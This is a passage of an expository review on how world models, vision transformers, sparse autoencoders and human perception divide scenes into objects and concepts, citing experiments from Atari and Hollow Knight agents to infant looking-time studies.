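*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called STORM playing Hollow Knight, a video game with detailed, moving scenery. STORM reconstructed the background accurately but missed the player's character and the boss it had to fight.

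The same thing happens with simpler graphics. In *Drama* (2024), a small world model often left the ball out of the frames it generated for Breakout, an Atari game where a ball knocks out coloured bricks. A larger version kept the ball in most frames. The small model also kept the ball in Pong, which has similar rules but no coloured bricks. Limited capacity seems to act as a penalty here, with the bricks using up capacity needed to represent the ball.

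An agent may play well even with a poor world model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reproduced five agents that play Pong about as well as their published versions. It then froze each world model and let a separate controller, trained on the real game, play inside it. The imagined games had errors in whether objects were visible, how the ball moved and how the paddle responded to actions. One likely reason the agents still win is that each real frame corrects the model's state during play, whereas errors accumulate in an imagined game.

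### Giving each object its own code

Zhang and colleagues' agent, OC-STORM, gives its world model a separate vector for each important object, along with a small image of the whole screen. A person marks these objects in about 6 to 12 frames, and a pretrained segmentation network then tracks them and produces the vectors.

The model compresses each object into 16 variables with 16 possible values each, which can hold up to 64 bits. It compresses the whole image into 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which can hold up to 160 bits. In Pong, the ball therefore has up to 64 bits of its own. The model also has to reconstruct the ball's vector, so leaving out the ball causes a large error in that vector even though the ball covers only a few pixels.

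On 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of training, OC-STORM averaged 135 percent of human performance, compared with 114 percent for STORM. It scored the maximum of 21 in Pong, where STORM scored 18, and 52 in Breakout, where STORM scored 41. The gain came mainly from the 13 games in which the segmentation network could track every object that mattered. OC-STORM averaged 186 percent on those games, compared with 148 for STORM, but only 83 percent on the rest, compared with 81.

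In Hollow Knight, OC-STORM beat the boss Mage Lord in 48 percent of fights, compared with 5 percent for STORM. Against Hornet Protector, OC-STORM won 100 percent of fights and STORM won 67 percent. These figures come from three training runs per boss.

OC-STORM recovers objects that STORM loses, but the user decides how many objects there are and which ones to mark. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes this dependence on annotated masks and lists agents that avoid it, such as SOLD, which learns slots and their motion from pixels alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that such methods still detect objects poorly in complex scenes.

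According to *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most object-based agents with world models are not designed for environments where objects appear or disappear. AXIOM's growing set of slots is one way to handle such changes, though so far only for very simple images.

### Games where objects bring no benefit

Adding objects lowered the score in several Atari games. The score fell from 11,434 to 6,441 in Hero and from 5,307 to 4,457 in Gopher. Both agents scored zero in Freeway. The median over all 26 games rose only from 42.5 to 43.8 percent of human performance, so a few large improvements account for much of the higher average.

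The results in Hollow Knight were mixed too. Against God Tamer, OC-STORM won 55 percent of its fights, compared with 70 percent for the baseline, but it earned more reward per fight. Neither agent beat Pure Vessel, one of the hardest bosses, within the normal training limit.

The format of the object information also matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave the world model masks of the same objects instead of vectors, the average was 107 percent, lower than STORM's 114. They explain that small masks lose detail, large ones take too much computation, and raw masks are noisy and hard to predict.

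Zhang and colleagues found object vectors unsuitable for walls and open spaces, so OC-STORM still needs the full image as input. The segmentation network may also confuse identical objects.

A model can also keep small objects by drawing the whole frame more accurately. DIAMOND, which generates frames with a diffusion model and has no separate objects, averaged 146 percent on the same games, more than OC-STORM, but needed almost 15 times as much computation.

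### When prediction or reward sets the price

Prediction changes what it costs to remember an object. Instead of a fixed default, the KL penalty in STORM and DreamerV3 uses what the model predicted from earlier frames:

KL(state inferred from the new frame ‖ state predicted from the past)

If a ball moves steadily and the model predicts it well, its new position adds almost nothing to this penalty. Random flicker in the background can't be predicted, so storing it adds to the penalty in every frame. OC-STORM also has an allowance, so training doesn't push the penalty below 1.

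This keeps the penalty low for storing a predictable ball but doesn't increase the benefit of storing it. In STORM, that benefit still comes largely from pixel reconstruction, so the model may leave the ball out anyway.

When a model predicts reward, the benefit of including an object depends on how much it improves that prediction. If knowing the ball's position turns an even guess about who will win a point into a certainty, including the ball saves one bit per point. A ball that takes 28 bits to describe, like the rectangle in the grey image, is therefore worth including after about 28 points, whatever its size. Even a large cloud is not worth including if it never affects the score.

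The drawback is that rewards contain little information. A game of Pong may go many frames without a point, while every frame has thousands of pixels. A model that learns only from reward may need a lot of play to discover the ball, and it could omit things that would matter for a different task. MuZero also learns to predict moves and position values, which gives it more to learn from.

AXIOM's slots have to explain the pixels, so an object gets a slot whether or not it affects the score. AXIOM chooses which interaction clusters to merge based on reward and motion, so the agent can ignore a difference between two situations without losing track of the objects in them.

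*Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) instead reconstructs only the parts of the image that matter for the task. A segmentation mask marks these parts, so the model isn't penalized for errors in the background. But if the mask leaves out a relevant object, the model learns to leave it out too. The method therefore also trains the world model to predict the mask, and ignores the image reconstruction error at pixels that the model marks as relevant but the original mask does not.

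### Do better slots lead to better plans?

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, tested whether an agent plans better when its slots match objects more closely. In their main task, PushT, a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. They trained a slot network called SlotContrast and saved copies as it went from separating objects poorly to separating them well. For each copy, they trained the same type of prediction model on its slots and used the same planner.

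The planner tries 300 sequences of actions and predicts the slots that each would produce. It keeps the 30 sequences that come closest to the goal, generates new ones like them and repeats this 30 times. Its measure of distance is

(1/K) Σₖ ‖predicted slot k − goal slot k‖²

where K is the number of slots. Every slot has the same weight in this formula, regardless of how many pixels its object covers. If a small cube has one of three slots, it accounts for a third of the terms. In a model that compares 256 image patches, a cube covering four patches would account for only 1.6 percent.

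Success in PushT rose with slot quality, but the gains levelled off once the slots were good. Across the saved copies, success had a correlation of 0.96 with foreground ARI and 0.94 with mBO. Nazirjonov and colleagues measured task success and did not score the predictions separately, so the evidence about prediction is indirect. The later copies had also trained for longer and may have improved in other ways, such as tracking.

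The model could plan well even with poor slots if it also had data about the agent's own position and was trained to fill in hidden slots. VideoSAUR's slots split objects and mixed them with the background, and planning with them succeeded 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.7 percent for SlotContrast. The position data and the training together raised VideoSAUR's rate to 85.3 percent. With SlotContrast, the position data added less than a point, and training with hidden slots lowered the success rate.

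In the second task, a robot arm moves a cube. The arm is large and easy to separate, so it dominates both of the usual quality scores, while the cube contributes little even though the task depends on it. Planning success levelled off early and followed the scores less closely. SlotContrast also put the arm and its shadow in the same slot, as the identifiability theorem implies for a shadow on a fixed floor.

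Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the appearance of the scenes without retraining the models. In PushT, the slot model was the most robust to new object colours. DINO-WM, which predicts image patches and has no slots, did only moderately worse, while LeWM, which is trained from scratch and represents the whole image as a single vector, failed badly. In the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM were about equally robust. The researchers attribute this robustness mainly to the pretrained DINO features that both models use. The slot model also used a newer version of DINO, so its small lead in PushT may not come from the slots.

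All three models failed when the objects were given new shapes. A block with a new shape moves differently when the disc pushes it, and having a separate slot for the block isn't enough to predict how.

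## Do large networks trained without an object prior form objects?

Slot networks, AXIOM and OC-STORM all set aside a place for each object before training starts, but most large pretrained networks don't. A vision transformer, for example, cuts an image into a grid of patches, keeps one vector per patch, and uses attention to update each vector with information from the others. If such a network groups the patches of a ball, it learned to because doing so helped with its training task.

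### Simplicity that nobody asked for

Some pressure towards simplicity remains even when the loss has no term for objects. One source is limited width. The small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 768 numbers for each position in a text, so it can't keep every detail of what came before. Another is weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, so a weight that barely improves the predictions shrinks. This amounts to encoding the weights under a normal distribution centred on zero, where a weight w takes w² / (2σ² ln 2) bits plus a constant.

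A further bias toward simple functions comes from the network itself and doesn't appear in the loss. Take a single unit with seven on-off inputs that outputs 1 if their weighted sum is above zero, and draw each weight at random, with positive and negative values equally likely. If all seven weights are negative, the unit outputs 0 whatever the input. This happens one time in 128, so specifying this very simple function by random draw takes 7 bits. Seven on-off inputs allow 2¹²⁸ different functions, and naming one from a complete list would take 128 bits. A single unit can't compute most of them, but Valle-Perez, Camargo and Louis reported a similar bias in deep networks in 2018. Gradient training tends to add to this bias by fitting simple patterns first. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites several later papers on the subject, including one from 2025 in which Teney and colleagues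 ask whether networks always need this bias.

These pressures favour objects only if representing objects is an efficient way to do the training task, so whether a network forms them depends heavily on the task.

### Patches that belong together

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the vectors of two patches reveal that both belong to the same object. They left each pretrained network unchanged and trained a small readout, called a probe, on photographs with object masks. For patches with vectors x and y, their best probe computes

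P(same object) = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

where W₁ and W₂ pick out a small number of directions, b is a constant and σ turns the score into a probability.

The probe multiplies the two vectors because it has to compare them. Suppose one number in each vector is +1 for patches of one cup and −1 for patches of another. The product of the two numbers is then +1 if the patches belong to the same cup and −1 if they don't. Their sum is 2 or −2 for the same cup and 0 for different cups, so no single cut-off separates the two cases. A probe that only added the vectors did clearly worse in the experiments.

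Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6 percent of the time. The table gives probe accuracy at the best layer of each of four networks of the same type and similar size.

| Network | Training task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | match the features of different views of an image | 90.2 |
| Supervised | name the main object | 84.2 |
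| CLIP | match images with captions | 82.9 |
| MAE | fill in the pixels of hidden patches | 76.3 |

The architecture is nearly constant, so the training task probably accounts for most of the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's task rewards features that stay with an object from one view to the next. MAE can do much of its task by continuing nearby colours and textures. Slot networks showed the same contrast when DINOSAUR changed the reconstruction target from pixels to DINO features.

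The signal also changes from layer to layer. In a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat, early layers of DINOv2 grouped similar surfaces. Middle layers separated the individual cars, and later layers increasingly treated all the cars as the same. Information about position also faded in the later layers. Li and colleagues think the network uses position to tell similar things apart, then drops it and reuses the capacity for meaning. If so, the network would be merging objects because its width is limited. But limited width can't be the whole explanation, because the signal was strongest in the last layer of the smallest DINOv2, which has the narrowest vectors.

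To find out whether the network uses the signal, Li and colleagues took the part of each vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches. A retrained readout's score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced that part with its average over the true object, the score rose to 37.0. Neither result seems like strong evidence, because shuffling part of a vector can do damage whatever that part encodes, and averaging over true masks supplies some of the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance.

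Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the high accuracy hides a limit. On everyday photographs, the probability that the probe gave to two patches of one object belonging together fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. The curve fits

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ is about 5.5 and the floor c is about 0.43. The part that depends on distance therefore halves about every four patches. Large objects suffer most. The probe recognised 97.5 percent of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6 percent in objects of 64 or more.

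Nearby patches tend to look alike, so Singal treats the decline as expected and puts more weight on the floor, which seems to reflect an object's class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Comparing the features for similarity gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The probe also grouped parts with wholes, so it matched a mug's handle to the mug as readily as it matched two patches of the mug to each other.

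Belonging to the same object should be transitive. If patches A and B belong to the same object, and so do B and C, then A and C should too. A relation that weakens with distance breaks this rule. On a long bus, it links each patch to its neighbours but may not link the front to the back. The network encodes useful evidence about which patches form the bus, and a clustering program could build an object from it. But these experiments don't show a single variable for the bus that one could track or move.

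### Virtual pokes

In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) looked for objects in what a model predicts will move together. They named the segments after Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist who studies how infants perceive objects. Their model, SpelkeNet, has 7 billion parameters and no slots. It learned mainly from internet video to predict optical flow, the distance and direction each part of an image moves.

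To find an object in a still photograph, the experimenters give the model a virtual poke, which specifies that one point moves by a certain amount while the camera stays still. The model then predicts the motion everywhere else. They repeat this for eight directions, with three random predictions each, and at every point average the dot product of the poke and the predicted motion. If they poke a mug two units to the right and the handle also moves two units right, the handle scores 4 and the motionless table scores 0. A spoon that drifts right in one prediction will usually drift elsewhere in others, so its average stays low. The points with a high average form the segment.

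Random completions matter because a poke can have several plausible results. If someone's hand moves, the rest of the body may stay still or move with it. An earlier method made a single prediction, which blurred these possibilities together and often merged neighbouring objects.

The test set has 500 images, from which the experimenters removed sky, ground and fixtures that don't move. When given one point on each object, SpelkeNet produced segments with a mean overlap of 0.68 with the reference masks. SAM 2, a segmentation model trained on human-approved masks, reached 0.62, and the DINO models at most 0.50. DINO tended to merge things of the same category, as expected from Singal's results. When the models had to find every object without points, SAM 2 had a higher overlap than SpelkeNet, 0.68 against 0.57, but many more of its segments matched no object in the test set. Some of those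 were printed logos or parts of objects, which are mistakes only if an object has to move as a unit.

This evidence is stronger than a probe's in one respect, because the grouping comes from the model's own predictions. It is close to the isolation test, which changes one object and checks what else changes. The number of bits needed to encode motion also offers a natural explanation for the grouping. SpelkeNet learns to predict the next piece of the flow, which minimises the number of bits needed to encode it. Once the model has the motion of one point on a rigid mug, encoding the motion of the rest takes few further bits, just as two patches that always turned together needed only one velocity.

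Poking an object at the bottom of a stack produces a segment that includes everything the object supports. The segment therefore depends on where one pokes. For example, pushing a plate moves the napkin on it, but pulling the napkin needn't move the plate. Grouping things that move together gives each segment a physical meaning, but it can divide the same scene in more than one way.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

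A model can predict very well and still lack the hidden quantities a physicist would posit. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The study tests whether the network organises its predictions around masses, relative positions and velocities, which together determine the motion in Newtonian mechanics. It doesn't test whether a network can divide a scene into planets, because the input already listed each planet's position separately.

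Their method, the inductive-bias probe, examines how a pretrained model generalises from a little new data. The experimenters invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, retrain the model briefly on each, and compare its answers on inputs it hasn't seen. With a finite number of states and yes-or-no answers, they calculate two scores:

- The first measures how consistently inputs in the same state get the same answer. It is low if the model splits one state into several.
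- The second measures how consistently the model distinguishes inputs in different states. It is low if the model merges states.

Both are needed, since a model that gives every input the same answer never splits a state but merges them all.

They applied these scores to transformers that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The model's top-ranked move was legal about 90 percent of the time. But its score for distinguishing boards was 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the same network without pretraining, while the score for consistency hardly differed. The pretrained models tended to merge boards that allow the same next moves. Telling such boards apart doesn't help a network predict the next move. The boards usually lead to different legal moves later, so the network may well encode the difference somewhere, but it didn't rely on it in the new tasks.

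On orbits, the transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But in the inductive-bias probe, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also retrained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five didn't include distance, although Newton's force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

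That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because the other model received the masses directly. The positions contain little information about a light planet's mass, which is in the formula but cancels out of the planet's acceleration and so hardly affects its path. But the lack of information about mass can't explain why the transformer's formulas also got the role of distance wrong, since the positions determine distance.

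*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with a random vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. They replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

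The limit on the network's memory, meaning how many past positions it could use, then helped determine which hidden quantities it represented. With 100 positions, a linear readout recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The first network's representation resembles Kepler's description of planetary orbits as ellipses, and the second's resembles Newton's explanation of orbits by force.

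The success with two positions is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

so acceleration is the only thing left for the network to work out. The sun's pull also had the same strength constant in every orbit. If that constant varied, two positions wouldn't reveal it, and the network would need at least a third. The Keplerian network also predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately, so the training loss alone gives no reason to prefer Newton. And because Liu and colleagues relied on linear readouts, it remains open whether their network would use forces in a new task.

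### Concepts inside language models

Researchers who study the inside of networks posit units of their own to explain what a network computes. These units are concepts, such as "starts with S" or "Einstein", and are objects only by analogy, since a unit for dogs doesn't track a particular dog through a story or represent how many dogs there are. But the researcher still has to decide how many units to posit and where one ends and the next begins, and a simplicity penalty determines much of this.

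The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the vector x that a language model computes at one point in a text and rebuilds it from a learned dictionary of directions d:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D + constant

The strengths f are never negative, and most of them are zero. Training typically minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

where the penalty grows with the number or total strength of the active entries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on GPT-2, with about 35 to 44 entries active at a time.

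This penalty applies to the dictionary entries in use rather than the dictionary's size, much as NEO's penalty applied to steps rather than codes.

Feature splitting occurs in sparse autoencoders when a larger dictionary replaces a broad entry with narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2, a small model from Google, with one entry for words starting with a lower-case L and another for those starting with a capital L. This split does little harm, because both entries are easy to interpret and a researcher can combine them.

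Absorption is harder to notice. The same researchers found an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed inactive on the word "short". An entry for "short" had absorbed the first-letter information. When they removed the first-letter direction from that entry, the entry no longer had a large effect on the model's spelling answer.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose a general concept is present in 25 percent of inputs and a more specific one in 5 percent, always together with the general one. If each concept has its own entry, an average of 0.30 entries are active per input. If the specific entry also represents the general concept, the general entry can stay off in those cases, and the average falls to 0.25 with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned this arrangement. They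 also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested. The penalty therefore favours an odd, grue-like concept such as "starts with S, except for 'short'".

### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing dictionaries by description length instead of sparsity. Someone who sends a vector with the help of a dictionary has to specify which entries are active and how strongly. If L of the D entries are active and each strength takes B bits, the message takes at most about

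L × (B + log₂ D) bits

A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active entries, but naming each one takes more bits. With a GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 entries, 65 of them active, and 7 bits for each active entry's strength, the description takes 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could also have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry would be active, but naming it would take 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006 with its strength. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms instead of adding them.) The comparison slightly favours the 25,000-entry dictionary, because it loses some detail and the other two methods lose none.

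The method was tested on handwritten digits by comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries contained dots and fragments, and very large ones contained nearly whole digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest description contained strokes that several digits could share. Attend, Infer, Repeat also learned stroke-like units from handwritten characters.

Description length also gives a rule for when to split a concept. Suppose A and B each occur in 10 percent of inputs, and the dictionary can have two entries (A and B) or three (A alone, B alone, and both together). If A and B are independent, they occur together in 1 percent of inputs. Encoding each entry separately then takes 0.94 bits per input with two entries and 0.95 with three, so two are better. If A and B occur together in 8 percent of inputs, three entries take 0.69 bits and two still take 0.94,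 so three are better. A penalty on the number of active entries favours three in both cases.

Whether "blue" and "square" remain separate concepts under a bit-counting penalty depends on the code used. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and shape, with two active for a blue square, or nine entries, one for each combination, with only one active. If entries are either on or off, naming two out of six takes 5.2 bits by the formula above and naming one out of nine takes 3.2, so describing the combinations takes fewer bits. But a code that names one of three colours and then one of three shapes also takes 3.2 bits, and it needs only six entries.

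### Dictionaries without basic units

Leask and colleagues examined researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would contain a complete set of a network's basic, indivisible concepts. To test completeness, they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries increased the error because they duplicated existing ones. Others reduced it, which meant the smaller dictionary was missing information. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", with no close match in a dictionary of 768.

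Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionary entries are indivisible by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It broke the entry for Einstein into concepts such as science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These components resembled entries in smaller dictionaries. But the second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so an entry may also contain something its components miss. Leask and colleagues leave open whether basic units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

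In an older experiment, the number of categories also depended on the researchers' settings. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained a readout to recognise names, dates and similar expressions in the language model BERT, and let it sort them into up to 32 categories of its own. Without further penalties, it used the equivalent of about three categories. Adding one penalty for using too few categories overall and another for hesitating between categories raised this to about seven. The categories also depended on the language model. Names of people formed a clear category in ELMo, but were grouped with countries and nationalities in BERT.

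### Back to single neurons

Dictionaries became popular because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in a vision network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. They also used this description to trace which neurons cause a given output.

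A description can be sparse even if some of its neurons have more than one meaning. One of the few neurons that matter for a given output could respond to a cat in one picture and a car in another.

If most neurons do turn out to have a single meaning, ordinary training has already sorted concepts into units without an interpreter's sparsity penalty. Researchers would then no longer have to choose a dictionary size, because the architecture fixes the number of neurons. But the network's designers chose that architecture, and a wider network can divide the same concepts among more neurons. A neuron with a single meaning may stand for "blue", "square" or "blue square".

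## Do people divide scenes as the shortest description predicts?

Psychologists have two old accounts of perceptual grouping, the process by which people divide what they see into things. The likelihood principle, which goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, is that people see whatever is most likely to be out there. The simplicity principle comes from the Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century, who thought the visual system settles on the simplest organisation of an image. In 1953, Hochberg and McAlister made simplicity measurable by counting the different items needed to specify a pattern. They proposed that people tend to see the organisation that needs the least information.

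The simplicity and likelihood principles often predict the same thing. In *Simplicity in perceptual organization*, van der Helm gives the example of a pattern that people see as a parallelogram partly covering another shape. Many hidden shapes would fit. The simplicity principle favours the one people report because it is simpler than an alternative. The likelihood principle favours it too, because the alternative would have to lie in a rather coincidental position for its edges to meet the parallelogram's where they do. MacKay's argument for the box behind the tree relied on coincidence in a similar way. For years, supporters of each principle presented figures that supposedly only their principle could explain, and the other side usually found an explanation too.

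### Are simplicity and likelihood the same thing?

Nick Chater argued in 1996 that the dispute was empty because choosing the shortest description is equivalent to choosing the most probable interpretation. Any set of probabilities can be converted into a code that gives the most probable interpretation the shortest description, and any code can be converted into a matching set of probabilities. Researchers widely assumed this equivalence by 2014, according to Thornton's *Infotropism as the underlying principle of perceptual organization*.

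The conversion is correct, but it doesn't settle which probabilities to use. If a code takes 10 bits for a square and 13 for an irregular hexagon, it implies that squares are eight times as common. Helmholtz's principle requires the real frequencies, so it could favor a different interpretation where irregular hexagons are common. Van der Helm (2020), in *Dubious Claims about Simplicity and Likelihood*, makes this the main objection to Chater, who showed that both principles can use the same formula but not that they use the same numbers in it. Van der Helm compares the mistake to equating force with energy because F = ma and E = mc² both have the form m times something. *Bayesian confusions surrounding simplicity and likelihood in perceptual organization* (2011) also distinguishes the subjective probabilities that a code implies from the objective ones that likelihood requires.

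Van der Helm also criticizes MacKay's remark that MDL has no apparent advantage over working with probabilities. He argues that the remark was really about Wallace and Boulton's method, which starts from probabilities anyway. Feldman (2004), in *Bayes and the Simplicity Principle in Perception*, reads Chater as having a weaker result, that the decisions of the two principles tend to agree asymptotically. They could still disagree about a single glance at a single figure.

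A weak point in van der Helm's position is the claim that every reasonable description language ranks things in about the same order of complexity. The invariance theorem allows description lengths in two languages to differ by hundreds of bits, while rival readings of a line drawing may differ by three bits. In the earlier chapter, van der Helm concedes that the evidence for a stable ranking is not solid proof. An experiment on grouping therefore can't test a simplicity penalty separately from a particular description language.

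### A broken symmetry and a missing swirl

If the left half of an eight-by-eight grid of black and white squares is random and the right half mirrors it, describing the grid takes 32 bits for the left half and an instruction to mirror. Swapping black and white in the right half requires only one more instruction, to invert. But van der Helm shows with a similar pattern that people no longer see the symmetry after the swap.

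Structural information theory, the best-known simplicity theory of perception, handles this case because its coding language includes only certain regularities, and inverted symmetry isn't one of them. Van der Helm defends this choice on both theoretical and empirical grounds. Still, the explanation depends on that choice, since a description of the inverted pattern in a general-purpose language would be almost as short as one of the original.

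Glass patterns are harder to reconcile with the simplicity principle. They are fields of dots arranged in close pairs, and when each pair lies along a circle around the centre, people see a swirl. Van der Helm reports that the swirl is about as strong when some pairs are black and others white as when all are black. If every pair has one black dot and one white dot, the swirl disappears. Yet these pairs are all identical, so the pattern should have a simpler description than a mix of black pairs and white pairs, and the swirl should be stronger. Van der Helm accepts that the principle's prediction is wrong here, and compares simplicity to gravity, a real force whose effects other forces can mask. The comparison may be right, but a principle that other forces can override is difficult to refute until someone specifies those forces.

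### Dots on a curve

A Bayesian model can make its language explicit and commit to numbers. Froyen, Feldman and Singh (2015), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Grouping*, treat an image as a mixture, in the same sense as the statistical mixtures that sorted seal skulls and brain cells. Each component is a smooth curve that scatters dots to either side. The prior favours short, straight curves, and a Dirichlet process prior governs how many there are. For a division of N dots into K groups of sizes n₁ to n_K, this prior is

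P(division) = Γ(α) αᴷ Γ(n₁) … Γ(n_K) / Γ(N + α)

where Γ(n) is (n − 1)! for whole numbers.

Froyen and colleagues tested the model on data from an older experiment, in which people looked at six dots and judged whether they formed one smooth contour or two that met at an elbow. They set α to 0.1. Leaving out the factors that all divisions share, a single group of six has a prior weight of 0.1 × 120 = 12, while the five ways of cutting the row in two have a combined weight of 0.64. Before the positions of the dots are considered, one contour is therefore about 19 times as probable as two, which amounts to a penalty of roughly 4 bits on the second contour. For the model to favor two contours, they must fit the dots better than one does by more than this penalty. With α = 1, the prior odds in favor of one contour would be less than 2 to 1.

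Across 343 arrangements of dots, the model's log odds accounted for 67 percent of the variance in people's log odds. This is good evidence that people trade fit against the number of contours similarly to the model, but it doesn't establish the exact penalty, which the researchers chose.

The model also reproduces a classic effect in grids of dots. If the columns are closer together than the rows, people see rows, and their preference grows with the ratio of the two distances. If the prior's penalty is proportional to a curve's length, the model's log odds follow a straight line, as an established law of human grouping predicts. Froyen and colleagues penalised squared length instead because it was easier to compute, which made the line slightly curved.

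The same length penalty caused a clear mistake in one display, where the model cut a long vertical row of dots into two segments, although the row looks like a single line. The model split the shaded square into strips for a related reason, since the language gave one long thing a higher penalty than two short ones.

The researchers divided a solid shape into parts by fitting a skeleton of curves inside its outline and treating each branch as a part. They compared the results with an experiment in which people saw a random shape, then a piece of it, and had to say where in the shape the piece had been. People did better the further the piece stuck out. The researchers measured how strongly a part stands out by the model's log odds for the division that includes it against the next coarser division that doesn't, and this accounted for 41 percent of the variation in accuracy. For parts, they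 set α to 0.001 instead of 0.1, which adds 6.6 bits to the penalty on each additional component. Using the same α for both tasks would have been a harder test of the model.

### Learning which shapes go together

Unlike the dot experiments, which required no learning, *Bayesian learning of visual chunks by human observers* (Orbán, Fiser, Aslin and Lengyel, 2008) studied how people learn to group unfamiliar shapes into units. People watched many scenes of abstract shapes, without being told that some shapes went together, and later judged which of two combinations looked more familiar. To explain these judgments, the researchers compared an associative learner, which counts how often each pair of shapes occurs together, with a Bayesian chunk learner, which uses Bayesian model selection to look for the smallest set of chunks that can encode the scenes.

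Counting pairs and finding the shortest description usually predict the same divisions, so a decisive test needs scenes where pair counts don't reveal the grouping. For example, suppose each scene contains shape A alone, B alone, C alone or all three, with equal probability. Each shape appears in half the scenes and each pair in a quarter, just as if the shapes were independent, so a learner that counts only pairs finds no grouping. But all three shapes occur together twice as often as they would by chance, and a learner that stores ABC as a unit can encode each scene in 2 bits instead of 3.

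When Orbán and colleagues designed scenes in which pairs of shapes carried no useful information, people still recognised the right combinations well above chance, as the chunk learner predicted. The chunk learner also reproduced earlier results, such as the finding that after people learn a group of three shapes, a pair from inside the group doesn't look familiar, even though they have seen the pair as often as the group. A separate entry for the pair saves no bits once the inventory contains the group.

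Whether such a chunk should be called an object is a further question. In later experiments, chunks that people had learned only from statistics guided their search and attention in the same way as objects with visible boundaries, so a chunk is more than a remembered combination. The familiarity test still calls for some caution because people take it only after the learning is over. Studies of artificial speech that used the same procedure, and in some cases the same recordings, have reached opposite conclusions about whether listeners store whole patterns or local associations.

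### The duck and the ball

The best-known case of people apparently merging two things into one comes from infants. Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants begin with a few principles about objects: an object's surfaces stay connected as it moves (cohesion), separate objects stay separate (boundedness), and an object travels along an unbroken path (continuity). *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995) studied such expectations at 4 months by measuring how long infants looked at one object or two after watching motion behind two narrow screens. In an earlier version of this experiment, an object went behind one screen and an identical one came out from behind the other, but nothing crossed the gap. When the screens were removed, infants looked longer at one object than at two, as if they had expected two.

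Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, tested whether a difference in appearance leads infants to expect two objects as well as a break in the path does. A toy duck and a ball took turns coming out from behind a single wide screen and going back, the duck on the left and the ball on the right. An adult would infer two toys. When the screen was removed, 10-month-olds looked longer at two toys than at one, but they had the same preference when they hadn't seen the toys come out, so there was no sign that they expected two.

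In a later experiment, Xu and Carey compared two age groups of 16 infants each, using a ball, a bottle, a cup and a book. The baseline trials used other toys, which infants had not seen come out from behind the screen.

| Age | Baseline, one toy (seconds) | Baseline, two toys | Test, one toy | Test, two toys | Infants who looked longer at two in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 6.6 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 13 of 16 |
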